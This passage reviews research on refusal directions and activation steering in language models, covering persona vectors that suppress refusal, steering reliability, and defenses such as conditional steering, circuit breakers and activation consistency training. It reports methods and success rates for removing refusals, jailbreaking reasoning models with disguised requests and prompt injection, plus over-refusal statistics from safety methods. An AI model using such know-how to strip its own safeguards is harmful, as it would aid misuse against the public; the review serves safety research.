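Refusals that follow an instruction appear to differ from other kinds. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions a researcher must use at once to control refusal reliably. When they told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining nuclear fission, even five directions together could not reliably control the refusals. Suppressing the directions had little effect in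 Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. The directions for safety refusals also did little to stop the instructed refusals.

However, Wang and colleagues built the two sets of directions differently. They found the safety directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts before any reply, and the general refusal directions by comparing activations at the end of finished replies, after the decision to refuse had been made. A direction found that late may represent a completed refusal without being able to prevent one. The safety directions' failure on instructed refusals is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal work differently, because it doesn't depend on the general refusal directions.

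### A persona that suppresses refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a model's persona affects refusal. They built a vector for a "compliant" persona and added it while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B processed 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Automated judges marked 42% of Llama's replies with the vector added as harmful. Zhong and Li class another 56% as degenerate, meaning neither refusals nor harmful.

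The cosine similarity between the persona vector and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so one is not simply the reverse of the other. But the label "persona" is doubtful, because half of the instructions used to derive the vector were to be open and informative, and the other half were to withhold, deflect or refuse. The vector therefore reflects the difference between answering and refusing at least as much as the difference between two characters.

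Zhong and Li argue that the model computes the refusal signal and the persona then blocks its expression. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%. But they removed it at the layer where they had added it, so this mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and that still restored refusal to 85.9%. When they removed it four layers later, the rate was 49.8%, perhaps because the change had by then spread to other parts of the activation.

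They also tried adding the refusal direction back. Adding it before the persona vector did not restore refusal in Llama, while adding it afterward raised the refusal rate to as much as 65.5%. This fits their account, but the failed attempt is hard to interpret. One safety classifier flagged 98% of the replies from that attempt as unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them. The two changes together may have broken the replies, in which case the result is weak evidence about where the persona acts.

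### What safety training added

Few of these experiments directly test whether the refusal direction is all that safety training added, because most studied only finished chat models. Wollschläger and colleagues cite concurrent work by Pan and others, which studied how safety fine-tuning shifts a model's representations and also found several independent refusal directions. Son and colleagues did train models further, but started from ones that already refused. After training on both kinds of refusal, the similarity between their two directions fell slightly in all three models, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama. The extra training may have sharpened the difference between the reasons for refusing.

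Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply, but their harmfulness signal hardly changed, and the team reports similar results for the refusal signal. If a model can stop refusing while its refusal signal stays nearly the same, its behavior must also depend on how later parts of the network use that signal. A full account of safety training would have to explain this later processing as well as the direction.

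### What defenders of the one-direction account can still hold

One direction may still be enough for the refusals the original experiments studied. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on their two newer models with one, two, three and five directions at a time. For safety refusals, adding or suppressing a single direction had nearly the full effect. Suppressing it worked in these models even when the prompt included an instruction to decline harmful requests, unlike in Llama 2 with its longer default prompt. The test used only 50 requests per setting, but its results agree with the earlier ones on 13 models.

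This is compatible with concept cones, because Wang and colleagues counted how many directions a researcher needs at once, while Wollschläger and colleagues counted how many different directions would work. Wang's team also found that different calculation methods produced distinct directions with comparable effects.

A defender can also argue that many kinds of harm lead to one common signal, as Arditi and colleagues first supposed. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between types of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also offers some support. Among its 11 refusal directions, those for safety and content policy are closer to each other than to those for unclear requests or missing abilities. Yet steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing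 harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all the categories, alongside other features that shape the style of the refusal.

The independent directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues are the hardest result to explain if refusal depends on one common signal, because suppressing them affects refusal without weakening the original signal. However, these directions were found through optimization, and the model may seldom rely on them. Researchers could test this by measuring the directions' strength on ordinary requests, without steering or optimized text. If that strength helped predict which requests a model refuses, beyond what the original direction already predicts, the case for one common signal would be much weaker.

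## How reliably steering works, and against what it should be compared

Most of the steering results so far are averages, such as a refusal rate over 100 requests or a mean score over 50 questions. A good average doesn't guarantee that a vector works on any particular input. Steerability is how far, and how consistently across inputs, a behavior responds to a steering vector. To assess a vector, a researcher needs to know:

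- how much the behavior changes on average;
- how much it changes on each input, and in which direction;
- whether the vector still works on prompts unlike those that produced it;
- what else changes, such as general knowledge or the fluency of the text.

### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, expressed steerability as a slope. They gave a model two-choice questions and subtracted its score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behavior. They measured this difference, $m$, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. Because the strengths average zero, the slope of the line is

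$s = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, m(\alpha_k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k^2}$

The vector pushes the model toward the behavior when the slope is positive and away from it when the slope is negative. The team calls inputs with a negative slope anti-steerable.

Suppose a researcher tests a vector on six questions at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The slope is then half the difference between $m$ at 1 and $m$ at −1:

| Question | m at α = −1 | m at α = 0 | m at α = 1 | Slope |
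|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The averages rise steadily, and at α = 1 the model picks the intended answer on four questions instead of three. But on a third of the questions, steering shifts the model away from the intended answer. On question 5, it changes the model's answer from the intended one to the other.

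### Reversed effects in real models

Tan and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2-Chat 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B with 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and AI risk. They built their vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery and colleagues had tested on seven behaviors, and kept half of each dataset for testing.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, and some behaviors hardly responded to steering. These counts need some care because a slightly negative slope may leave the model's answer unchanged, and a vector with no real effect would also give negative slopes on about half the inputs through noise alone. However, in some datasets the slopes formed two separate clusters, one of them below zero, which noise around zero would not produce.

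Part of the variation came from the answer labels. The team had randomized which letter marked the intended answer, so the vector should not have contained a preference for A or B. Steering still worked better for one letter, which was B in a dataset on corrigibility and A in one on whether the model knows it is a language model. Questions with "Yes" and "No" answers showed a similar bias. These labels explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

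To test generalization, the team added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior being steered, then applied vectors built without those instructions. Behaviors that were easy to steer on the original prompts were usually easy to steer on the altered ones. The rank correlation was 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, where 1 would mean that the behaviors ranked in the same order on both sets of prompts. But steering had less effect on the altered prompts on average, particularly in Qwen.

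Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

The two models largely agreed on which behaviors were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But both models saw the same questions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the behavior from the effect of the questions that represent it. A behavior might look impossible to steer because the questions about it were poor.

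### Signs that a vector will be unreliable

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for an explanation in the activations. Braun used the same method on 36 datasets with Llama 2-Chat 7B and found two measurements that predict how reliably a vector will steer.

One is the agreement between the contrastive pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ and $v$ is the steering vector, the agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector:

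$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$

Different sets of pairs can produce the same vector. The differences (2, 0), (3, 1) and (1, −1) average to (2, 0), with an agreement of 0.89. The differences (2, 5), (2, 4), (2, −5) and (2, −4) also average to (2, 0), but with an agreement of only 0.41. No pair in the second set differs mainly in the direction of the vector, so the vector describes individual inputs badly even though it describes the average well. Braun found that higher agreement predicts more reliable steering.

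The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Suppose examples with the behavior average 4 along the vector and those without it average 0. The groups hardly overlap if each spreads about 1 to either side of its average, but with a spread of about 4, many examples with the behavior look like examples without it. Steering was more reliable in datasets with better separation.

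A researcher can compute both numbers with little work before steering anything, and use them as an early warning that steering may be unreliable. Braun interprets low values as a sign that the model doesn't represent the behavior along a straight line, so adding one fixed vector can't capture it. The correlations fit this explanation, but carelessly written pairs could also lower both numbers. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vectors. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions, but none was clearly more reliable, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer with all seven. This makes the wording of the prompts a less likely cause, though it doesn't rule out problems with the questions. All of this evidence comes from one model.

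### From multiple choice to written replies

Tan and Braun both relied on multiple-choice questions, and Panickssery and colleagues had already found that a refusal vector could change which letter a model picked without changing its written replies. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. Llama 2-Chat 7B, steered with a corrigibility vector, chose the option authorizing a change to its programming, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization.

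The team proposes four requirements for a test of steering:

1. It should use open-ended text, like the setting in which people will use the model.
2. It should take account of the probabilities the model gives to different continuations, as well as the text it happens to produce.
3. It should allow comparison between different behaviors.
4. It should compare the steered model with a suitable baseline, such as the same model without steering.

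Next-word probabilities can show an effect of steering that is not visible in the generated text. The team added a vector for myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked the model whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter option", but "immediate" had been just as likely as "latter" to be the next word, with a probability of 0.39. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words. Steering seemed to have failed in this sample, but it could have seemed to succeed if the model had randomly picked the other word.

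To meet all four requirements, the researchers took 50 open-ended prompts from Panickssery and colleagues and had GPT-4 write continuations that either matched or opposed a behavior. They then measured how steering changed the probability of each continuation. The table covers the quarter of the continuations where the unsteered model's preference for the behavior was weakest. The numbers are changes in rescaled log-likelihood, so larger values in both columns are better:

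| Method and goal | Increase for matching continuations | Decrease for opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-Time Intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, less hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Inference-Time Intervention finds the attention heads that best distinguish true statements from false ones and shifts their activations toward those typical of true statements. It made truthful continuations more likely and untruthful ones less likely. The corrigibility and myopia vectors lowered the likelihood of both the continuations that matched the target behavior and those that opposed it, though the opposing ones fell further.

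Pres and colleagues conclude that Contrastive Activation Addition is less effective than previously reported. Their test measures how steering affects sentences that GPT-4 wrote and that Llama might never produce, a limitation they acknowledge. It therefore doesn't overturn the earlier free-text results, in which steering raised GPT-4's ratings of the model's own replies for both corrigibility and myopia. Both results could be right if steering changes the replies but also makes the model's predictions worse in general.

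### New tasks and several vectors at once

Vectors that work on written replies can fail when the task changes. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tested 36 vectors for writing style on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers tuned each vector on short general questions, which gave it the best chance of success. Formal tone, bullet points and a step-by-step structure were among the easiest styles to steer in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the hardest. The researchers suggest that steering works best on styles that models already tend toward and that affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines.

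The same vectors often had less effect when the model wrote an email or, especially, a summary, but tweet style became much stronger. A different automated judge scored these tasks on a different rating scale, so some of the gap may come from the scoring.

Combining vectors caused further losses. With two vectors, the average score for the intended traits fell by at least 15 points out of 100 under every method. Methods that preserved more of the traits often made the text less coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the intended style. A user who wants a model to be concise, formal and cautious about medical advice would need to combine vectors.

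To build each vector, the researchers prompted the same model to write in the style and kept only the replies that an automated judge found to express it. Prompting therefore worked at least some of the time, even for styles that the vectors failed to produce, though the paper doesn't emphasize this comparison.

### One strength for every condition

Researchers often tune the steering strength for each experiment, but someone running a model for the public would probably choose it once. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fix the strength in advance and then apply three tests, which they call gates. Steering must control the behavior on ordinary prompts, preserve the model's other abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes. They tested eight behaviors on six models, using multiple-choice questions.

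On refusal, the team reports full results for two methods on four models, and all eight combinations failed the first gate. The underlying numbers are less bleak. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer for Contrastive Activation Addition. The role prompt gives the model a part to play, and Base64 is a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols:

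| Model | No steering | Steering | Steering, role prompt | Steering, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Steering increased the probability in every model. It still failed the first gate, which requires a high enough final score, a large enough improvement and consistent results. These thresholds may suit a company deciding whether to rely on steering, but failing them doesn't mean steering had no effect.

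The Base64 results are poor evidence against steering. Every model's score fell to about 0.5, which is what guessing gives with two options. A small model that can't read an encoded question has to guess, whether or not it is steered. Showing that the encoding disrupted the steering, and not just the model's ability to read the question, would require the unsteered model's score on the same encoded questions.

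The third gate has a similar problem. Ding and colleagues divide the worst score under changed prompts by the score on ordinary prompts, so a vector can pass because it had little effect to begin with. Only Gemma with Contrastive Activation Addition passed. Its score fell to 0.48, no better than guessing, but that was still 83% of its starting score of 0.58. Llama 2-Chat 7B fell to a slightly higher score, 0.51, but failed because it had started at 0.77.

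On refusal, Contrastive Activation Addition passed the second gate in all four models because it preserved general abilities well enough. Inference-Time Intervention, which did best for truthfulness in the tests by Pres and colleagues, had larger side effects here and failed in all four.

### Related methods across many models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran the broadest test across models, with up to 36 models from 14 families. People sometimes cite it as evidence against steering vectors in general, but it didn't test Contrastive Activation Addition or the refusal direction. It tested three other methods:

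- DoLa compares the model's word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favors words that gained probability in between. It is meant to make answers more factual and doesn't add a vector.
- Function vectors summarize a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that contain worked examples, then adds the result to a prompt without examples.
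- Task vectors serve the same purpose, but the researcher takes a whole activation from a prompt with examples and puts it in place of the activation on a new prompt.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Most of the other models did not improve, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa's developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues also found that an error in the original calculation had exaggerated some of DoLa's gains.

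For the other two methods, the team used 11 simple word tasks, including translation and naming capitals. They compared each steered model with the same model when its prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which steering reached a given fraction of that accuracy:

| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
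| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even after researchers searched for the best settings, function vectors fully matched the performance of a prompt with five examples in only 28% of cases. The best layer and strength varied between models and tasks, and the researchers found no feature of the models' design that consistently explained the differences.

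These numbers provide little direct evidence about refusal, since none of the tasks involved it and none of the methods builds a vector from harmful and harmless requests. They do show that generalizing from one model family is risky. Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction on 13 models from five families, so their result has broader support than the original claims for DoLa.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

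Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one shows whether a vector has an effect. It doesn't show whether anyone should use the vector, because a sentence in the prompt might do the job better. *AxBench* (2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how strongly the concept appears, how well the answer follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The table shows seven of the methods in the benchmark:

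| Method | What it changes | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained edit | 0.741 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one untrained direction | 0.239 |
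| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along the direction of one feature | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It scored below even the difference in means, although researchers had hoped that its features would work well for steering. Prompting scored more than three times as high as the difference in means, the method behind most of the refusal research. Raising the steering strength didn't solve the problem, because the model then followed the user's instructions less well.

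LoReFT edits activations and did better than both methods that change weights, so the ranking doesn't show that changing activations is inherently worse. ReFT-r1 uses only one direction, like the difference in means, but scored more than twice as high because training chose the direction for its effect on the output. Much of the gap therefore comes from how researchers find the direction. The difference in means did best in a separate test of detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a vector that is excellent for detecting a concept can still be mediocre for producing it.

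*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains the steering on examples of preferred and rejected replies, both to add a concept and to suppress it. This method did consistently better than earlier training objectives on four sizes of Gemma and came much closer to prompting, but still did worse.

How prompting and steering compare also depends on the behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer* compared the two across several categories and rated how strongly the intended trait appeared:

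| Category | Steering | Prompting Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering and prompting performed similarly on personality traits and misaligned behaviors, but prompting did far better on personas and public figures. According to the paper, this is because steering can strengthen a tendency but has difficulty supplying specific knowledge. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model draw on everything it has learned about her, which would be hard to convey with one vector.

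### If prompting does as well, is steering pointless?

Someone who only wants a different kind of reply has strong reasons to use prompting instead of steering. Prompting works through an ordinary API, doesn't require searching for a layer or strength, and usually matches or beats a steering vector. One prompt can also contain several requests, whereas steering vectors interfere with one another when combined.

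Researchers have a different reason to steer, which is to learn which internal patterns produce a refusal. Prompting a model to refuse doesn't reveal this, but changing one direction while keeping the prompt fixed tests that direction's influence. Son and colleagues, for example, isolated the parts of their refusal directions that were specific to missing knowledge and to safety. In a matched example, adding the first made the model explain its refusal by what it didn't know, and adding the second made it give safety reasons. Prompting could have produced both explanations, but it would not have linked them to those directions.

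Unreliable steering also weakens the evidence that a vector represents a behavior. If a vector reverses the behavior on a third of inputs, the average effect shows that later layers respond to the vector, but it is hard to argue that the vector represents the behavior. Son and colleagues also found that adding their directions increased refusals by very different amounts in different model families. Wang and colleagues point out that even when adding a vector works, this doesn't establish that one direction can reliably control a behavior. Researchers who use steering as a causal test therefore need to report effects on individual inputs as much as engineers do.

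Steering can also work where a model ignores its prompt. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes models that handle both images and text and have little safety training. One such model was told that questions about trading bitcoin were not allowed and that it should refuse them, but it still tried to answer. The researchers instead derived a vector from activations on refusals they had written themselves, so they didn't need the model to obey the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* reports that its method for suppressing a concept withstood attacks in the user's text that defeated instructions in the prompt.

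But prompts can also override steering, as Llama 2's default system prompt did when Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction.

Finally, refusal may be unusually well suited to steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the difference in means as performing strongly on refusal, though it bases this on earlier studies, including the one by Arditi and colleagues. One plausible reason is that a chat model can already refuse, so the vector only has to trigger an existing behavior. Another is that the first few words of a reply often settle whether it is a refusal, and the model can then continue in the same manner, whereas playing Marie Curie or keeping up a rhyme takes specific choices throughout the text.

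The poor results on refusal in *FaithSteer-BENCH* don't refute this, because Ding and colleagues measured which of two written answers the model preferred, and such preferences don't reliably predict refusals in free text. A better test would take a vector built from harmful and harmless requests, fix its strength in advance, and compare it with a carefully written system prompt on the same requests. It would count the harmful requests that each method refuses, the harmless ones that it wrongly refuses, and the requests on which the model's behavior shifted in the opposite direction from the one intended.

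## Using internal directions to monitor and strengthen safety behavior

Defenders have used internal representations when choosing training data, during training, and while a model runs. Each use risks over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request. Because most requests are harmless, even a small increase in over-refusal can affect many users.

### Adding refusal only when a condition holds

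Adding a refusal vector to every input also makes the model refuse harmless requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST, a method that adds the vector only when the input meets a chosen condition.

1. Build a refusal vector. The team combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 pairs of reply openings, one refusing and one complying, and applied principal component analysis to the activations.
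2. Build a condition vector the same way, from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones from the Alpaca collection.
3. When a new prompt arrives, measure how closely its activation at one layer lines up with the condition vector.
4. If the result falls on the harmful side of a threshold, add the refusal vector at every later step. Otherwise leave the model alone.

This puts a switch $f$ into the usual steering formula:

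$x' = x + f\,\alpha v$

where $f$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and the side that counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the search chose to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. A low score therefore marked a request as harmful. The threshold separates two particular collections of prompts, and it may not separate harmful from harmless requests in general.

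CAST raised refusals of harmful requests in all seven models the team tested. The paper gives exact figures for three:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

If Hermes 2 Pro received 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, CAST would at these rates stop 64 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 1,400 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful replies would do.

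The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless examples for the condition vector. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested CAST on other data while developing a competing method. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 93.5% to 97.9%, but accuracy on GSM8K's math word problems fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. On Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. The team found that many math questions, which resemble neither the harmful prompts nor most everyday instructions, wrongly triggered the condition.

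XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, would have missed most of this damage. It consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Llama 3.1 8B's compliance on it fell only from 93.6% to 87.6%. Defenders therefore also need to test ordinary requests that have nothing to do with safety.

Kwon and colleagues' own switch averages the activation's cosine similarity to a refusal direction over all layers, and turns steering on only if the average is positive. It left GSM8K accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.3% in Llama. The method tries to make refusals more useful by adding an explanation and a safe alternative. It doesn't aim for more refusals, and it produced about as many as the unsteered model. In Llama, the share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22% to 61%, but the share that offered an unsafe one also rose, from about 2% to 13%.

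A defender can also read a direction and raise an alarm without using it to steer the model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on their harmfulness signal. When Kwon and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts from other collections, it missed many. CAST made the opposite kind of error, but both methods had trouble with prompts unlike those used to set them up.

### Configurable refusal in models that see images

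Some developers want a model to refuse whole subjects that aren't harmful, such as everything outside a school's biology course. *Steering to Say No* addresses this problem in image-and-text models. The researchers build a refusal vector from refusals they wrote themselves and train a small separate network to adjust the main model's activations. The network learns to output the activation with the refusal vector added for questions outside the permitted subjects, and the unchanged activation for permitted ones. A further training term makes the adjustment respond to the image as well as the text.

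The researchers tested Idefics3 8B, InstructBLIP 7B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on questions from two collections. Each training run used 200 permitted and 200 forbidden questions. According to human raters, the models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of forbidden questions, depending on the model and subject. The models wrongly refused at most 0.5% of permitted questions in the easier collection and up to 10.5% in the harder one.

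The researchers also removed the parts of the training that keep the model answering permitted questions. In one comparison, LLaVA still refused 95% of forbidden questions, but its refusals of permitted questions rose from 0.5% to 97%. The refusal vector was enough to make the model refuse, but the network needed the removed training to learn when to use it. The test used ordinary questions, so the results don't show whether a user could deliberately get around the restriction.

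### Circuit breakers

Safety training usually teaches a model to begin a refusal. If a jailbreak gets past that opening, the model may still be able to write the rest of a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the internal states that produce the harmful answer. The work grew out of the earlier representation engineering paper, but it doesn't train on a refusal direction, which the team left to future research.

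The training uses two sets of text, one of which contains harmful replies. For a model that already refuses well, the team removed the harmful requests from this set so that the model would process the replies without first starting to refuse. The other set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, refusals that the model should keep.

The team freezes one copy of the model and trains small added matrices in another. Let $r_0$ and $r$ be the frozen and trained copies' activations on a harmful reply, and $q_0$ and $q$ their activations on ordinary text. Training reduces

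$L = c_s \max(0, \cos(r_0, r)) + c_r \lVert q_0 - q \rVert$

The first term falls to zero once the new activation on harmful text is at right angles to the old one. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weighted equally. If the trained model starts a harmful answer, the later layers receive an activation they can't use to continue it, and the text becomes incoherent or stops.

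The team tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from HarmBench, both plain and with nine kinds of attack. Average compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, only fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Some of the attacks altered the model's internal representations, which makes the result stronger than one based on prompts alone.

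MT-Bench doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that touch on dangerous subjects. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, measured this after retraining models with circuit breakers on harmful conversations that unfold over several turns. They were also developing a rival method. The results for Llama 3 8B are:

| Measure | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
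| Successful attacks, ActorAttack | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Successful attacks, Crescendo | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.3% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

Circuit breakers gave good protection and hardly changed MMLU accuracy, but they sharply increased over-refusal. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training also disrupts harmless requests whose activations are close to those of harmful ones, such as a question about what meth does to the body. X-Boundary adds a training term that pushes the activations of these harmless requests away from those of harmful ones.

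Lu and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker models on different data, so the table doesn't show how often the published ones over-refuse. The data probably explain part of the increase, since ordinary fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations raised the PHTest figure to 57.3%. But they can't explain all of it, because X-Boundary used the same source of conversations and produced far fewer false refusals.

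### Activation consistency training

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its reply, which gives it more opportunities to talk itself into complying. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained such models to process a disguised harmful request as they would process the plain one. The method, ACT, works as follows:

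1. Pair a harmful request with a rewritten version that gets past the original model's refusal.
2. Run the plain request through a frozen copy of the model and record the activations at the tokens that end both prompts. These are usually about six tokens of the chat template, just before the reasoning begins.
3. Run the disguised request through the copy in training, and adjust it until its activations at those tokens match the recorded ones.
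4. Train on harmless instructions as well, keeping their activations as they were.

With $h_0$ for the frozen copy's activations and $h$ for those of the copy in training, the third step reduces

$L = \sum_{l}\sum_{t} \lVert h_{l,t}(\text{disguised}) - h_{0,l,t}(\text{plain}) \rVert^2$

over every layer $l$ and shared token $t$. The method needs no example refusals, but it relies on the original model to refuse the plain request. If the original would answer that request too, matching its activations teaches the new copy nothing about refusing.

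The team used about 100 harmful pairs for each of five models: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B. To test the defense, they trained a second language model to attack each defended model, with up to 40 attempts per request. The attacker succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against the original models. After ACT, it succeeded on 0% or 1% against three models, 14% against Qwen3 1.7B and 33% against Gemma.

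For comparison, the team trained the same models to copy the original's whole response to the plain request, including its reasoning. The attacker succeeded against these models on up to 57% of requests. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that favored compliance, models trained with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on whole responses lost much of their resistance. This suggests that training with ACT fixes the refusal before the reasoning starts. Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT in 2025, had found copying responses slightly more effective against jailbreaks, but they tested models without extended reasoning.

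ACT lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, more than training on responses did. The circuit-breaker results showed that MMLU is a poor measure of over-refusal, so it remains unclear how often models with ACT refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

The team also used ACT against prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in text that a model has been asked to process. A trained attacker still succeeded in 37% of cases with GPT-OSS and in nearly all cases with Gemma. ACT therefore seems to protect better against disguised harmful requests, for which the model already has a refusal response.

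### Screening data before training

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers can find a persona vector by using a system prompt to bring out the trait. They can then project possible training data onto the vector to flag data likely to shift the model's behavior, as Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) explain in *Genesis Steering*. A developer runs each example through the model, measures how far its activations lie along the vector, and reviews high-scoring examples or datasets before training.

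A dataset's score should be compared with the average score of the model's own replies. If those replies average 2 along a sycophancy direction, training on replies that average 6 would probably make the model more sycophantic. Training on replies that also average 2 might change little, so a dataset could score above zero and still be safe.

False alarms here waste a reviewer's time or discard useful examples, but they don't directly cause the model to refuse a user. They could still lead to over-refusal if the discarded examples were mostly helpful answers to sensitive questions.

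Screening also depends on having a good vector. *Steering to Say No* used the persona-vector method to make image models refuse forbidden subjects. On the biology test, human raters found no refusals in three of the four models and a 2.5% refusal rate in the fourth. The researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which the models largely ignored, leaving little refusal in the activations to measure. This was a test of steering, but a developer screening data would face the same problem with any trait that a prompt can't bring out.

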